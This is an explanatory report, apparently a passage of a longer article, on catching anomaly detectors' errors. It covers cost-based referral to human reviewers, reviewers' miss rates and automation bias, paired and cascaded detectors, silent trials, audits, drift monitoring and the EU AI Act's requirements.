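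If the two versions miss the same anomalies, the team can test the detector's features by training a simple classifier on them, as Reiss and colleagues did. For unusual facial expressions, the classifier worked well on DINO's features, so labels or guidance would help more than a larger network. On features from the network trained from scratch, its AUROC was only 66.0. Those features contained little information about expressions, so the detector needed better ones, which a pretrained network or a new measurement might provide.

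The evidence so far suggests that for tables and sensor readings, model capacity stops being the main limit fairly early, often with a few thousand parameters or a set of decision trees. After that, better attributes and a handful of labels usually help more than extra capacity. Larger models help more with images, because a useful description of a photograph is hard to write by hand and large pretrained networks supply one.

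These tests need more anomalies than many users have. With 20 held-out anomalies, an improvement in sensitivity from 80% to 90% is a difference of two cases, which could easily be luck. A hospital or factory with so few anomalies can't tell whether a larger model misses fewer of them, even if it scores much better on a public benchmark.

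## How can the system around a detector catch its errors?

A hospital or factory that can't get a better detector can still change what happens after the detector scores a case. The simplest change is to send doubtful cases to a person instead of either raising an alarm or passing them as normal.

### When to ask a person

Suppose a review costs $C_R$ and the reviewer is always right. If a case has a calibrated probability $p$ of being an anomaly, the average cost is $p\,C_{FN}$ with no alarm, $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$ with an alarm and $C_R$ with a review. Review is the cheapest of the three when

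$$\frac{C_R}{C_{FN}} < p < 1-\frac{C_R}{C_{FP}}.$$

Suppose a missed anomaly carries a loss of 100, a false alarm 10 and a human review 1. To minimize the expected loss, a person should review every case whose probability of being an anomaly is between 1% and 90%. If review weren't an option, the detector should raise an alarm whenever that probability is above about 9%.

C. K. Chow published the original form of this rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two errors with equal costs. If a review costs a fifth as much as an error, cases with an anomaly probability between 20% and 80% go to review. Only which of the three ranges a probability falls in affects the decision, so a detector's probabilities need to be accurate mainly near the two thresholds.

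The range narrows as reviews get more expensive, and in the example it disappears when a review costs about 9.1. *How to Allocate your Label Budget?* (2023) sets a much stricter limit, that a review may cost no more than the base rate times the cost of a miss. At a base rate of 0.1%, that is only 0.1. But this limit comes from comparing reviewing every case with never raising an alarm. A team that reviews only suspicious cases can justify spending far more on each review.

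The amount of review needed also depends on how well a system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

Referral can also help detectors that learn without labels. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Rejection* (2023) compared several ways of choosing which cases to refer, and one ranked best under all three cost settings, including one where a miss cost ten times as much as a false alarm. When a false alarm instead cost ten times as much as a miss, this method cut an autoencoder's average cost per case from 0.83 to 0.50.

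However, a probability range only catches cases where the detector is uncertain. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity from novelty. A case is ambiguous if it lies where anomalies and normal cases overlap, or where the model is too simple to separate them. It is novel if it is unlike anything in the training data. A classifier can give a novel anomaly a probability near zero, and nobody will review it. A separate check on the distance from the training data catches some of these cases, but an anomaly that resembles normal data passes both checks. The review band that Bougaham and Frénay proposed has the same gap.

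### An "uncertain" output for welds

*Trustworthy Abnormality Detection from Welding Images Through Class-Conditional Conformal Learning* (Chen and Zeng, 2026) tested a three-way choice on photographs of welds from a public competition. The competition's rules set the cost of a missed fault at 3,000 and of a false alarm at 30. A review costs 20 for a good weld and 41 for a faulty one, and correct decisions also have small costs. With these figures, a weld should go to review under Chow's reasoning if its probability of being faulty is between about 0.7% and 41%.

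That works only if the probabilities are right, and neural networks are often overconfident about rare faults. Chen and Zeng therefore added a conformal test, which uses held-back welds to set separate limits for good and faulty welds. If exactly one label passes the test, the system accepts that label. If both or neither pass, the weld is ambiguous, and the system picks whichever of the three actions has the lowest expected cost.

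The table gives the average cost per weld for two versions of the same network, one with ordinary training and one whose training gave extra weight to faulty welds.

| Method | Weighted network | Weighted, reviews cost 10 times as much | Ordinary network | Ordinary, reviews cost 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 7.49 | 7.49 | 33.85 | 33.85 |
| Cost rule for every weld | 9.15 | 10.50 | 9.44 | 11.28 |
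| Review every ambiguous weld | 5.87 | 17.46 | 7.96 | 15.58 |
| Cost rule for ambiguous welds only | 5.89 | 6.49 | 9.21 | 9.59 |

With the ordinary network and no review, the system did worse than flagging every weld, which would cost about 30. Adding an "uncertain" output helped that network a lot. With the weighted network, applying the cost rule to every weld was worse than having no review option. That should not happen with calibrated probabilities, and Chen and Zeng found that weighting improved fault detection but worsened calibration.

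The savings in the expensive-review column, where the last row looks best, come from better automatic decisions and involve no human review. At ten times the normal price, a review costs at least 200 and a false alarm only 30, so flagging a doubtful weld is always cheaper than asking someone to look at it.

The test set contained 100 faulty welds among 4,552, so each extra miss adds 0.66 to the average cost. The weighted network's improvement from 7.49 to 5.89 is therefore equivalent to avoiding fewer than three misses. Chen and Zeng repeated the experiment 100 times, but only with different splits of the calibration data. The network and the test welds stayed the same, so the repetitions give little evidence of how the method would do on new welds.

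Chen and Zeng also assumed that reviewers are always right, which they name as a limitation. If reviewers missed 10% of the faulty welds they saw, the upper end of the review range would fall from 41% to about 3%. A weld with a 20% chance of being faulty should then trigger an alarm without review, because the risk that a reviewer would wrongly pass it outweighs the cost of a likely false alarm.

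### Reviewers who rarely see an anomaly

The same correction works for any set of costs. If reviewers miss a share $m$ of anomalies and raise no false alarms of their own, review is cheapest when

$$\frac{C_R}{(1-m)\,C_{FN}} < p < \frac{C_{FP}-C_R}{C_{FP}+m\,C_{FN}}.$$

With the earlier costs of 100, 10 and 1, the range shrinks mainly from the top.

| Share of anomalies that reviewers miss | Cases to review |
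|---|---|
| 0% | 1% to 90% |
| 10% | 1.1% to 45% |
| 30% | 1.4% to 23% |
| 50% | 2% to 15% |

Even experts can realistically miss 30% of anomalies. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the 50 inserted cancers. About 1% of all the mammograms they read in that period showed cancer. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the images showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed during normal work.

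Besides the base rate, the two settings differed in that the radiologists knew the laboratory session was a study. But Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real, which would have reduced misses in the clinic. The most likely explanation is that people who rarely see an anomaly raise their threshold, requiring stronger evidence before they report one.

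Adding more reviewers may not help if they all do this. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because voting amplifies whichever answer most people give. The students had only brief training, so the figure is a poor guide to professional reviewers, but voting would have the same effect on any reviewers who are wrong more often than right.

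Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 users of a medical labelling app. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the unlabelled images. Users also got feedback on images with known answers. When 50% of these feedback images showed cancer, rather than 20%, users missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms.

Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also worked well. With feedback at 20%, the combined yes-or-no answers of nine people missed 28% of the cancers. When the researchers used the known images to correct the users' probabilities, first for each person and then for the group, the miss rate fell to about 9%, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%. The users had been too cautious. Before the group correction, about three quarters of the images they rated between 29% and 43% on average were cancerous.

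A detector should reduce this problem because real anomalies make up a larger share of the cases people see. In the invented example of 100,000 cases, 8% of the alarms are real, compared with 0.1% of all cases. But 8% is still close to the 10% base rate at which the students missed half.

One recent experiment found the opposite pattern. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. When 90% of the images were smooth, people classified 62% of the smooth ones correctly, compared with 72% when the set was evenly mixed, but they did better on the rare kind. After a long run of identical answers, they were more likely to wrongly switch to the other answer. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expected a more even mix and adjusted their answers to fit.

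The results may differ because the participants had different expectations. The radiologists knew that cancer was rare and the students knew the proportion in advance, but the instructions for the galaxy task didn't mention the mix. If so, reviewers who don't know how rare anomalies are will raise more false alarms, and those who do know will miss more anomalies. Pesenti and colleagues recommend warning reviewers that the mix may be uneven. That warning could make reviewers miss more anomalies, so a team that gives it should also insert known anomalies and count how many its reviewers find.

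The reviewer's threshold can matter as much as the detector's. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, simulated security analysts who escalate an alert only if a logistic regression gives it a probability of 70% or more. These simulated analysts missed 32,490 attacks. With calibrated probabilities and a threshold of 9%, chosen by treating a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm, misses fell to 2,286 and false alarms rose from 9,285 to 20,396. The simulation measures the effect of the threshold but doesn't test how real analysts behave.

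### Reviewers who trust the detector too much

A reviewer who sees the detector's verdict may simply adopt it, which is called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were wrong more often than one would hope from a real product, and people might come to trust such a system less as they used it.

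The effect was much smaller in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, where people gave a diagnosis before they saw the AI's. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. On those figures, the feedback helps overall if the AI is right more than about a quarter of the time. But students missed more cases of disease after seeing the feedback. Their accuracy fell by 3.4 points on the images that showed disease, even though it rose by 4.4 points overall.

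*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes following wrong advice from overlooking a problem that the system did not flag. The second matters more for anomaly detection, because people can become less careful with cases the detector doesn't flag, including ones they would otherwise have checked. According to the paper, asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice reduces over-reliance. Explanations reduce it only when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone, and otherwise they can increase it.

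The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if the correction took extra work. Reviewers similarly have a reason to dismiss a detector's alert if dismissing it takes one click and confirming it takes a page of forms.

### Two detectors instead of one

A second detector can catch what the first one misses, provided it misses different things. If each of two detectors misses 10% of anomalies and their misses are independent, both miss the same anomaly only 1% of the time. If they share a blind spot, the figure can be as high as 10%, and the second detector adds nothing. In between, if each misses a share $m$ and their misses have a correlation of $\rho$, they miss together with probability

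$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m).$$

With a correlation of 0.5, two detectors that each miss 10% still miss 5.5% together.

The table shows two independent copies of the detector from the 100,000-case example.

| | One detector | Alarm if either does | Alarm only if both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 10 | 1 | 19 |
| False alarms | 999 | 1,988 | 10 |
| Precision | 8% | 5% | 89% |

If the system raises an alarm whenever either detector does, it prevents nine misses but adds 989 false alarms, or about 110 for each miss prevented. Lowering the single detector's threshold to get the same 99% sensitivity added 999 false alarms per miss prevented, so an independent second detector would be a much better way to reduce misses.

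Real detectors rarely make independent errors. If two detectors both read the pump's temperature and vibration, neither will find a crack that changes neither of them. An anomaly that is hard for one model to detect tends to be hard for others, and models trained on the same labels have the same gaps. Adding a second sensor therefore usually helps more than adding a second model on the same data. Shared blind spots are also hard to check for when anomalies are scarce. If 5% of anomalies escape both detectors, a test on 20 anomalies still has a 36% chance of showing no joint miss.

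### A cheap detector in front of a better one

In a cascade, a fast detector checks every case and sends only the suspicious ones to a slower, better detector. This saves time, but if the first detector passes an anomaly as normal, the second never receives it. If the first sends on 98% of anomalies and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 93%. Even with a perfect second detector, the cascade could not catch more than 98%, so the first detector needs a low threshold for flagging cases.

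In *CARE*, Chao, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a cascade of this kind for time series. A small autoencoder scores each stretch of readings, and a second small network estimates how confident the system can be that the stretch is normal. The 20% of stretches with the lowest confidence go to CrossAD, a large detector. The rest keep the autoencoder's score, converted to the same scale as CrossAD's, so a high score could still raise an alarm.

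Across eight datasets, the cascade took about a third of the time CrossAD took alone. Its average AUC-PR was 0.295, against 0.275 for CrossAD. Most of that gain came from one set of server data, where AUC-PR rose from 0.465 to 0.569. On the same data, however, a second measure of detection fell from 0.764 to 0.744. The cascade seems to have kept the large detector's quality, but the evidence that it did better is weak.

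It matters which 20% goes to the large detector. On four of the datasets, the trained selection gave an average AUC-PR of 0.453, compared with 0.352 for a random 20%. The selecting network learns from CrossAD's scores, treating the lowest 70% in the training data as safe. Chao and colleagues warn that if this share is set too high, the system can treat more anomalies as safe and miss them.

Sending a fixed 20% of readings to the large detector is also risky when anomalies come in bursts. In the heart recordings, 16% of readings were anomalies, so the small network had to rank nearly all of them in the top fifth for them to reach CrossAD. During a widespread fault, more than a fifth of readings could be abnormal, and some would be left to the small model. A fixed confidence threshold would avoid this, but the large detector would have to handle the extra readings.

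### Trying a detector out in silence

In a silent trial, the detector scores real cases but nobody acts on the scores. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes one such trial at Britain's National Health Service, in which software checked chest X-rays for abnormalities while radiologists worked without seeing its output. The team then reviewed the results and used them to choose settings and prepare the safety documents.

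A silent trial, in which doctors can't see the alerts, shows whether a detector works on local equipment and patients. It also gives the hospital data for setting its own threshold, because the score needed for a given sensitivity can differ widely between hospitals, as it did for Epic's sepsis model. Hidden alerts can't influence which patients doctors diagnose, so *TRIAGE* recommends silent use as an unbiased way to find out whether probabilities have drifted.

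A silent trial doesn't measure whether staff respond to alarms, because they don't receive any. It can also take a long time. *The silent trial* lists having enough patients among the conditions for success. At a base rate of 0.1%, collecting the 300 anomalies needed to show a miss rate below 1% takes about 300,000 cases. Practice also varies widely, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a review that found no formal guidance for silent trials in health care.

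### Checking the cases that raised no alarm

The direct way to find the anomalies a detector missed is to check a random sample of the cases that raised no alarm, but this takes many checks when anomalies are rare.

The invented detector raises no alarm on 98,911 cases, ten of which are anomalies. An auditor who checks 1,000 of them at random has about a 90% chance of finding no anomalies. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor must check about 25,600 cases. At five minutes each, that takes more than 2,000 hours.

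An audit that finds no missed anomalies still leaves the detector's sensitivity uncertain. If 1,000 audited cases contain no anomalies, the $3/n$ rule puts the anomaly rate among unflagged cases below about 0.3%, which allows up to 297 misses. Since the detector caught 90 anomalies, its sensitivity could be anywhere from 23% to 100%.

Auditors can find more misses by checking more cases from just below the threshold, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. In the example, the 9,000 highest-scoring unflagged cases contain nine of the ten misses, so a random sample of 1,000 from that group would contain one miss on average. Auditors still have to check some low-scoring cases, because an anomaly in the detector's blind spot can score as low as any normal case.

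An organisation learns of some misses later, when a customer reports a fraud or a pump breaks down. Comparing these with the detector's old scores takes little effort, but it leaves out any miss that nobody discovers. The organisation can also plant known anomalies, as Evans and colleagues suggest after doing so with mammograms. This tests the detector and its reviewers together under normal working conditions. The estimated miss rate is still rough, since missing 15 of 50 planted cancers is compatible with a true rate between 18% and 45%. Planted cases are also limited to kinds of anomaly that somebody already knows.

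### Drift and fallback plans

A detector can also get worse after a successful launch, for example when a factory changes supplier or a hospital buys a new scanner. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* recommends watching for changes in scanners and patients, for failures, and for differences in performance between groups. It is unclear how often organisations do this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence about how they monitor, adapt or retire their models.

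The number of alarms is the easiest thing to monitor, but it is a poor guide to misses. The invented detector raises 1,089 alarms per 100,000 cases. If its sensitivity fell by half, it would raise 45 fewer, a drop that would be hard to notice because the total typically varies by about 33 by chance. A rise in the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.2% would be obvious, because it would add about 200 alarms. Monitoring inputs and scores also reveals changes in false alarms more readily than changes in misses, because nearly all the data are normal. Detecting a fall in sensitivity requires labelled anomalies from audits, planted cases or later reports.

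Operators also need a plan for cases the detector can't score, for example because a sensor has failed or a scan is unreadable. If the software treats a missing reading as normal, a broken sensor can cause a long run of misses. The same paper on brain scans recommends deciding in advance how people will review unusable scans and uncertain outputs. People can review a few such cases, but a team that can check 1,100 cases can't take over all 100,000 when the detector breaks down. A plant might then fall back on fixed temperature limits, or switch the pump off if that is safe. Relying on a person who seldom has to act is risky, as Uber's crash in Arizona showed.

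### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will make some of these safeguards compulsory for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy throughout their life, though the Act sets no maximum miss rate. Developers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this. The Act also requires robustness against errors and faults, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve it.

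Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that they must also remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output. Awareness may not be enough, given how far even very experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions. Having reviewers decide before they see the system's output, or planting known anomalies to test them, would be a stronger safeguard. The Act also requires monitoring after a system goes on sale, but *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that the Act doesn't settle who is responsible when a person and an AI system reach a decision together.

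These duties don't apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery. A sepsis detector would probably come under the later date, while detectors of financial fraud are exempt from the high-risk class.

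Article 15 doesn't specify which measure of accuracy a developer has to report, so a developer could satisfy the wording by reporting a high AUROC and still leave the miss rate unknown. A hospital that buys a detector should therefore ask for its sensitivity and false-alarm rate at the threshold the hospital plans to use.
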